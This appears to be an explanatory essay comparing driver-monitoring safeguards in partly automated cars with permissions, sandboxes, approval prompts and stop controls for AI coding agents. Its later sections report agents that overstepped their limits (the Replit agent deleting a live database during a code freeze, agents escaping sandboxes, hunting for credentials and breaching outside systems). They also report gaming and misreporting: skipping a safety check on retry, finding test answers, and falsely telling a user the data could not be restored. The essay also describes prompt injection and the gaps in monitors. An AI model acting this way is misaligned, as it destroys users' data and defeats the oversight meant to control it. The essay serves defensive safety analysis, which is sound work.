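The 20 crashes alone are weak evidence. With two million cars on the road, some would crash even if the update had halved the risk, and a fair test would compare crashes per mile driven on Autopilot before and after the update. The camera test is more informative because it shows that the improvement depended on a sensor that a driver could block. Making the protection opt-in is also a serious weakness, since few people turn on optional protection. After Apple introduced a feature that silences an iPhone while its owner drives, a national survey found that only about one owner in five had set it to start automatically.

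The inquiry appears to have had no published outcome by October 2026. Tesla now relies mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes, but Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not operate when the camera cannot detect the eyes, for instance in poor light. Some drivers deliberately exploit this. A fail-safe monitor would treat an undetectable driver as inattentive, and would warn the driver or not allow assisted driving to continue. That would also annoy attentive drivers whenever the light was poor, much as false stops from a dusty light curtain annoy machine operators.

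An NBC investigation found 43 videos of Tesla drivers asleep or distracted with the driver-assistance system on, 17 of them from 2026, and 13 cases in which drivers in California were fined. One owner admitted sleeping at the wheel and explained that the system had improved, according to a Russian report of the investigation, *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026). The videos show that a car can keep driving while the person at the wheel sleeps, but not how often this happens.

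On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. Investigators had not confirmed from the car's data that FSD was on. NHTSA was already examining FSD in about 3.2 million vehicles, but mainly over whether it detects poor visibility and warns the driver. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* describes that examination as a typical step before a possible recall.

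### How drivers adapt to reminders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to film volunteers in borrowed cars. In a study published in 2020, ten people drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. By the end, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using the automation. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without it.

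In a 2024 IIHS study of the reminders, fourteen people who had never used Autopilot drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered nearly 20,000 km with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every 5 km. In about half the cases, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, which shows that torque is a poor measure even of where the hands are.

The drivers usually responded within about three seconds, typically by nudging the wheel, and the number of warnings that escalated fell by almost two-thirds over the month. But video showed the drivers looking away and doing other things more often as they learned how the reminders worked. Anyone who saw only the car's data would have thought they were becoming more attentive. The study covered only 14 volunteers and one model of car, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but other drivers would probably adapt to the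 same reminders in the same way.

Better reminders can keep a driver's eyes on the road, but that may not be enough to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had volunteers supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about 30 minutes. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to avoid an object in its path, either a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers attributed these crashes to the drivers expecting the car to avoid the object.

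The 28% figure may overstate the risk on public roads, because volunteers on a test track can assume the organisers will keep them safe. But no camera would have flagged these drivers, since they were looking in the right direction. Telling them about the system's limitations beforehand did not prevent the crashes either.

### What IIHS requires of a safeguard

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partly automated cars. It rated none of the 14 systems "good". Lexus's Teammate was "acceptable", two systems were "marginal" and 11 were "poor", including both of Tesla's. IIHS had tested the Teslas with software from before the recall.

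To earn a good rating, a car must monitor both where the driver is looking and whether the driver's hands are on the wheel or ready to take it. Its reminders must escalate quickly and use more than one sense, such as sound and vibration. If the driver still does not respond, the car must slow down, call for help and prevent the driver from using the automation again on that trip. None of the 14 systems met all the requirements for monitoring the driver.

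Some of the requirements are ordinary interlocks. The automation must not work if the driver's seat belt is unfastened or automatic emergency braking is off. These conditions are much easier to check than attention, and a driver who wants to use the automation has a reason to meet them.

The ratings measure how well cars meet criteria that IIHS chose, not how many crashes each safeguard prevents. Some experimental evidence supports the criteria. In a 2015 NHTSA study, drivers prompted after two seconds of disengagement were more attentive than those prompted after seven. Visual alerts combined with sound or vibration were also better than alerts of only one type at getting drivers to take control when the car unexpectedly changed lanes.

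### Emergency braking switched off in Tempe

Five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a system to drive without human supervision, but during testing one employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The car was a modified Volvo with factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the accident investigators' report on Tempe, the radars of the two systems could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber had also programmed its own system to wait one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms.

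Uber's system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before responding. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h when the system recognised the emergency and hit her at about 63 km/h.

A rough calculation shows what the delay cost. At 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres a second, the car was about 23 metres from her when 1.2 seconds remained. If it had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, its speed at that point would have been

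√(19.4² − 2 × 7 × 23.3) ≈ 7 metres a second

That is about 25 km/h, or somewhat more allowing for the time the brakes take to build up. A pedestrian is far more likely to survive being hit at that speed. Volvo later simulated the crash with its factory braking active. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, but the simulations agree with the simple calculation that earlier braking would have made a large difference.

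Switching off a safeguard that conflicts with new equipment can be justified if something equally good replaces it. Uber relied instead on the attention of one operator, having cut its crews from two people to one a few months earlier. The operator streamed a television programme on her phone throughout the trip, and the NTSB found that Uber had no adequate way of dealing with operator complacency. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on during tests, removed the one-second delay and returned to two-person crews.

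### The case for monitoring

A driver monitor can be useful without ensuring full attention, provided it prevents attention from collapsing. This is the strongest reply to the objection that a monitor offers little beyond a false sense of security if drivers can satisfy it without paying attention.

Suppose someone drives 10,000 km a year with partial automation, the system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km, and the driver is inattentive 5% of the time (all figures here are invented). On average, 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 errors a year happen while the driver is inattentive. An improved system makes one such error every 10,000 km, but the driver trusts it more and is inattentive 20% of the time, so the number falls to 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 a year. If the driver trusts it enough to sleep the whole way, the number rises to 1 × 1 = 1 a year, twice as many as with the worse system.

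Complacency cancels out the benefit of better automation only when inattention grows faster than errors decline. A camera that reliably wakes a sleeping driver or interrupts a long look at a phone prevents the worst case, even if it cannot detect daydreaming. It would probably have helped in the Mountain View and Tempe crashes, where the drivers were not looking at the road.

This argument supports cameras much more than torque sensors. It also supports consequences that drivers cannot cancel by nudging the wheel, such as losing the automation for the rest of the trip.

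### Limiting where the car drives itself

Carmakers can also depend less on the driver's attention, for example by restricting the automation to roads it can handle. Tesla's instructions said that Autopilot was for divided highways without cross traffic, but the software allowed it on any road where it could detect lane markings. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot struck a lorry crossing its path on a highway with junctions, and the driver of the Tesla died. In 2017, investigators recommended that Tesla and other carmakers build such limits into their systems. Five other carmakers replied with steps they were taking, but Tesla did not respond. In March 2019, another driver died in a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida.

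Tesla argued that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where it is suitable. NTSB regarded use on unsuitable roads as foreseeable misuse, a concept also used for machinery in ISO 12100. NTSB's view seems better, since the car can already determine what kind of road it is on and a restriction would work without the driver's cooperation. But limiting Autopilot to divided highways would not have prevented the Mountain View crash. To prevent it, the restriction would also have had to exclude complicated interchanges with worn markings, which are harder to map and change over time.

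Another option is to remove the need to watch. In a Level 3 car, the driver may stop watching under set conditions but must take over when the car signals. UN rules for such cars give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. That is much longer than the Mountain View driver had, but a Level 3 car still needs monitoring because the driver must be awake and in the seat. A Level 4 car must reach a safe state without human help, so within the conditions it is designed for, safety depends entirely on the technology and not on the driver's attention. China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in July 2026, to take effect a year later.

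Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles of Level 2: the person drives and the machine monitors. Boredom does not affect a machine's monitoring, and people who are steering have a reason to look at the road. But emergency braking also has gaps. In Mountain View, the Tesla's emergency braking was on but did not react to the barrier ahead, because its designers had built and tested it to recognise vehicles.

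## Permissions, containment and stop controls for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools. It can run commands, edit files, query a database or send an email, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. Its user, much like the driver of a partly automated car, watches a system that usually gets things right. Unlike the driver, who can see the road, the user often sees only a list of commands, and a single command can delete a company's records in under a second.

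Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software. Their safeguards are similar but not identical to some of those on machines and trains.

### A tag, a lock and a vigilance button

A written instruction, such as "never touch the live database", is like a tag on a switch because it warns against an action without blocking it. Developers often keep such instructions in a file that the agent reads, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined security rules in 481 public files of this kind. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how strictly the study defined a match.

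Claude Code can enforce the rule "Never run npm publish", which forbids releasing a software package to the public, by recognising and blocking that exact command. It has no such control for "Never put customer secrets in logs", because something has to judge what counts as a secret. The two rules look alike in the file, so a developer may believe that both are enforced when at most one is. The study counted controls that exist, whether or not developers had switched them on.

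Unlike a tag, a written instruction addresses the machine itself, which usually follows it. Yan cites a finding that removing one sentence about the scope of a task raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. Written instructions are therefore well worth having, but they are a poor last defence.

Withholding a credential from an agent resembles using a lock. A credential is a password, key or digital token that gives access to a system, and an agent without one for the live database cannot delete it, however it interprets its instructions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this arrangement in the web version of Claude Code. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the files and network addresses it can reach, and the user's sensitive credentials stay outside. When the agent uploads code, a separate program checks the request,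 including whether it goes to the permitted branch of the project, and only then attaches the real credential.

Withholding a credential from an agent works only if the agent can't reach anything else that gives the same access, just as a trapped-key interlock works only if nobody has a spare key. A padlock's only key is in one person's pocket, but copies of a credential may be left in files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching files and settings for other credentials.

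An approval prompt, which pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses an action, resembles the vigilance button in a train cab. Both record a response but not whether the person was paying attention. Unlike the button, the prompt fails safe, because the agent stays paused if nobody answers, and it describes a particular action, so an attentive person can prevent that action. But a user who approves by reflex may authorise the action that causes an accident, whereas a driver who presses the button by reflex only keeps an alarm from being raised.

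### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes, but the agent deleted the app's live production database. It had also failed to follow an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025).

The agent's messages afterwards described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and attributed it to panic. These messages are weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted. The database setup explains more. In an announcement reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Replit acknowledged that its apps had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data. An agent that could edit development data could therefore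 also destroy customer data. The code freeze was an instruction with no technical control to enforce it, like a tag on a switch without a lock.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did (Fortune, 2025). Someone who believed the agent might have given up, which is a good reason to keep backups and restore controls that people can use without the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within days. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its restore system and developed a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes without risking the live code. Tom's Hardware quotes him saying the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically".

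That is true of the route the agent took, but Replit's documentation describes another that remains partly open. The agent can edit the development database, and a person must switch on editing before changing production data by hand. But when the user publishes the app, changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables and columns, also apply to production. If the agent deletes a table in development and someone publishes without checking, the table can disappear from the live app too. Requiring a person to publish is much safer than giving the agent direct access, but the protection still depends on that person's attention.

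### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve individual actions by reflex.

People may well approve agents' requests without checking them properly, but a high approval rate doesn't show that they do. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Approval rates also depend on the type of request, because a plan gives people far more to disagree with than a command to run some tests. The useful measure is how many dangerous requests people stop.

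Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous commands from a coding agent, using 1,053 paid testers who knew that they were being assessed but not on what. Partway through a session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary approval prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. People stopped six of the 116 that it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

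Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and people guarding a live database might check more carefully. The low stakes are a weaker objection to the decline within sessions, because early and late prompts came up in the same test environment.

Independent studies found better, though still not good, performance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these seven. The figure falls to 32% if we exclude a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many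 people would welcome and 30 of 34 participants approved.

Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions referred to them. The reason is unclear, but writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger.

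An agent's request for permission can look harmless when the danger comes from its earlier steps. For example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the action are both permitted, but the auditor would receive invoices that the user had ruled out sending. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of permission prompt on 80 volunteers who made 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. With a short conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. A full history of the agent's actions reduced this to 32.5%, and a prompt that also stated the combined consequence reduced it to 24.2%. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance,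 but the overall fall is large. The median decision time also rose, from 16 seconds to 33.

| Study | How common unsafe requests were | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompt | One per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 1 in 2 | 55.0% |
| Yan, every action | 7 in 18 | 40.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full history | 1 in 2 | 32.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 1 in 2 | 24.2% |

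The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but people did worst where unsafe requests were rarest, and such requests are probably rarer still in ordinary work. The volunteers who faced an unsafe request every other time had good reason to stay alert, so their results probably overstate how well people do in practice.

Warning developers about the risks of AI agents is unlikely to be enough to make them review each action closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents involving agents and 43% among those who did not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and have more prompts to answer,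 but the difference remained after adjusting for how much developers used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent developers in general.

Many users turn off the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Unlike taping down a dead-man switch, this requires no tampering, because the product offers the setting. As with machine safeguards, the incentive is to save a little time at every interruption.

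### Fewer prompts

A sandbox reduces interruptions by letting the agent work freely inside a boundary and ask permission only to cross it. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut the number of prompts by 84%. In a hypothetical case, a developer gets 100 prompts a day, including one dangerous prompt every ten days. If a sandbox cuts the total to 16 a day and the dangerous prompt remains, the share of prompts that are dangerous rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 160. The developer then has more reason to check each prompt carefully and more attention available to do so.

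The boundary has to cover both files and network access, because an agent with an open network connection could send out any secret it can read. According to Anthropic's documentation, even this isolation does not eliminate risk. An agent can still damage a project it has permission to edit, and it can leak data through any connection the sandbox allows.

Auto mode reduces interruptions differently, by having a second AI model check each risky action and block it if it looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. This gives it some of the independence that the Therac-25's software checks lacked.

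Anthropic found that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. The check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so users have little reason to switch it off.

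Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm. Auto mode became the default on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

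Auto mode is hard to place in the hierarchy of controls because it needs no human action at each step, like an interlock, but relies on judgement, like a supervisor. An agent without a credential can never use it, whereas a check with a 17% miss rate will let an action through if the agent goes too far often enough.

### When the isolation has a gap

Technical boundaries fail too, usually because somebody configured them for the wrong danger. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes several such failures. Claude Code used to process some of a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so hostile settings could take effect before the user answered. Anthropic changed the order. In another product, data could leave through a network address that the designers had approved because the product needed it. The sandbox worked as configured, but nobody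 had considered everything the address allowed. Anthropic added a check on the requests themselves. In general, Anthropic found that well-established isolation software held up, while a component it had written itself failed.

Failures in the companies' own tests had more serious consequences. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that its agents had likely carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI both suspended some work while they strengthened their controls. In September, an OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during training. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other tool use by its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to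 the Press Trust of India.

Suspending the work was the right response, and the irradiator plant in San Salvador never did so when its radiation monitor failed. But the September incident shows that other gaps can remain after one is corrected. A check like the verification step in lockout would help. Before a company lets an agent start, it could confirm from inside the test environment that outside systems are unreachable, and repeat the check after every change.

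### Where the industrial analogy fails

Much of machine safety consists of anticipating how people might bypass a guard. Unlike a press, an AI agent may bypass a safeguard itself, because it pursues a goal and tries alternatives when something blocks it. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and found the answers to a coding test in a project's history. In one incident, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Operators at Soreq and Illiopolis also mistook a working safeguard for an obstacle, but with agents the machine itself bypasses the safeguard.

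This undermines the reliability calculations used for interlocks. A performance level describes random failures, which are no more likely when they would help the machine complete its task. A gap in an agent's permissions may be harmless for months and then matter every time exploiting it would help with a task. Attackers add to the problem by planting instructions in web pages or files that the agent reads. On one benchmark, these attacks succeeded against an Anthropic model in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts.

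Software permissions also change much faster than machine guards. Claude Code went from version 2.1.246 to 2.1.322 in the 78 days to 12 November 2026, about one increment a day, based on the versions that the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* checked. A remote tool can change its behaviour after the user has approved it, so approval should expire, or at least be reviewed whenever the tool changes.

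Some tasks also need broad access. An agent that repairs live databases must be able to alter them. One compromise is to allow the dangerous function but make it slower and narrower, as the setting mode on a machine does. Anthropic's desktop product for office work offers folders that the agent can read and write but not delete from. It also gives the agent a limited token for each session, which someone can revoke without cancelling the user's own access.

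Software is in one respect easier to make safe than machinery, because a deleted database, unlike a crushed hand, can be restored from a backup. If a company keeps a separate copy of its database where the agent can't reach it, a deletion causes a few hours' interruption instead of a permanent loss. The company can also try a command on a copy first.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked for a database update. The agent ran exactly the command requested, but the command also deleted three tables, though nothing in its wording indicated this. A trial run in an isolated copy revealed the loss, and the agent then backed up the database and ran only the part the user needed.

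### Approval for irreversible actions

Some questions about a command depend on what the user wants, which is the best reason to keep asking people even if an automated check stops 89% of dangerous commands and people stop 14%. "Clean up old branches" might mean the copies on the user's own computer or the ones that colleagues share. The automated check's misses were mostly mistakes of this kind, and the user can clear up the ambiguity in seconds if the prompt names what will be deleted.

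Users also seem to want agents to check in before risky actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted this before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether an action could be undone as well as whether it was allowed.

Approval prompts take little of the user's time if there are few of them. Suppose an agent attempts five irreversible actions each working day, or about 1,100 a year, and one in 200 is unwanted. An automated check with a 17% miss rate would let through about 0.9 of the 5.5 unwanted actions each year. If the user also reviews all 1,100 actions at 33 seconds each, the reviews take about 10 hours a year. A user who catches half of the unwanted actions that the check missed spends about 22 hours for each one prevented, which is well worth it to protect a live database but far too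 long for a scratch file.

If the user catches only 5% of them, as Anthropic's testers did with the commands that auto mode missed, the time required rises to more than 200 hours. The case for human approval therefore depends on prompts being rare and stating the consequence. Somebody must also have correctly identified which actions are irreversible, and the deleted tables show that this is not always obvious. Approval makes sense as an addition to backups and restricted credentials, and the Replit case shows how little protection remains without them.

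### Stop controls that the agent cannot alter

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Typing "stop" gives the agent another written instruction, which is least reliable when the agent is already ignoring instructions. An emergency stop on a press does not depend on the press following an instruction, and the equivalent for an agent is a control outside it that ends its process and revokes its credentials.

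Commands that an agent has queued can still run after the agent is shut down, just as pressurized oil in a press's accumulator can still move the press after the power is cut. In one incident at Anthropic, auto mode blocked deletions an agent had queued that would have destroyed hundreds of processors' worth of training work. A stop control should cancel queued commands and stop any other agents that the first one has started. The designer also has to decide what a safe state is, because halting halfway through a database update could leave the data unusable.

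A stop button is also limited by how quickly the user reacts. In a hypothetical case, an agent deletes 50 messages a second and its user takes three seconds to press the button, by which time 150 messages are gone. Limiting the agent to one deletion a second would reduce that to three. Automatic stops help when nobody is watching. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if no user is present.

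The case for putting the stop control beyond the agent's reach holds even if the agent has no goals of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see its models pursuing such goals in practice. But an agent that treats a failed safety check as an obstacle could treat a stop control the same way. A repair agent may need access to the live database, but hardly any task requires an agent to change its own stop control, permissions or activity log. Blocking such changes therefore hardly ever interferes with work, and gives users little reason to defeat the block.

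Isolation can still make a product harder to use and monitor. Anthropic's desktop product originally ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, where no component could grant exceptions. When the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside the virtual machine, while the code that the agent runs stayed inside. The company considers this a minor loss of security. Although the isolation contained the agent more tightly, it also kept out customers' security software, so companies could not monitor the agent live.

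### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. A coding agent is not high-risk under the Act merely because it can delete files. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and override that output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

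These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The law entered into force in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The stop button described in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is an engineering control, provided it works without the AI system's cooperation. Making overseers aware that they may rely too much on the system is much closer to training, and awareness may not be enough, since the developers who knew most about incidents were not the most careful. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, so a provider might claim to comply by adding an approval prompt that people nearly always accept. Regulators could clarify what it means to oversee a system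 "effectively" by asking providers to plant dangerous requests among ordinary ones and report how many the overseers stopped.
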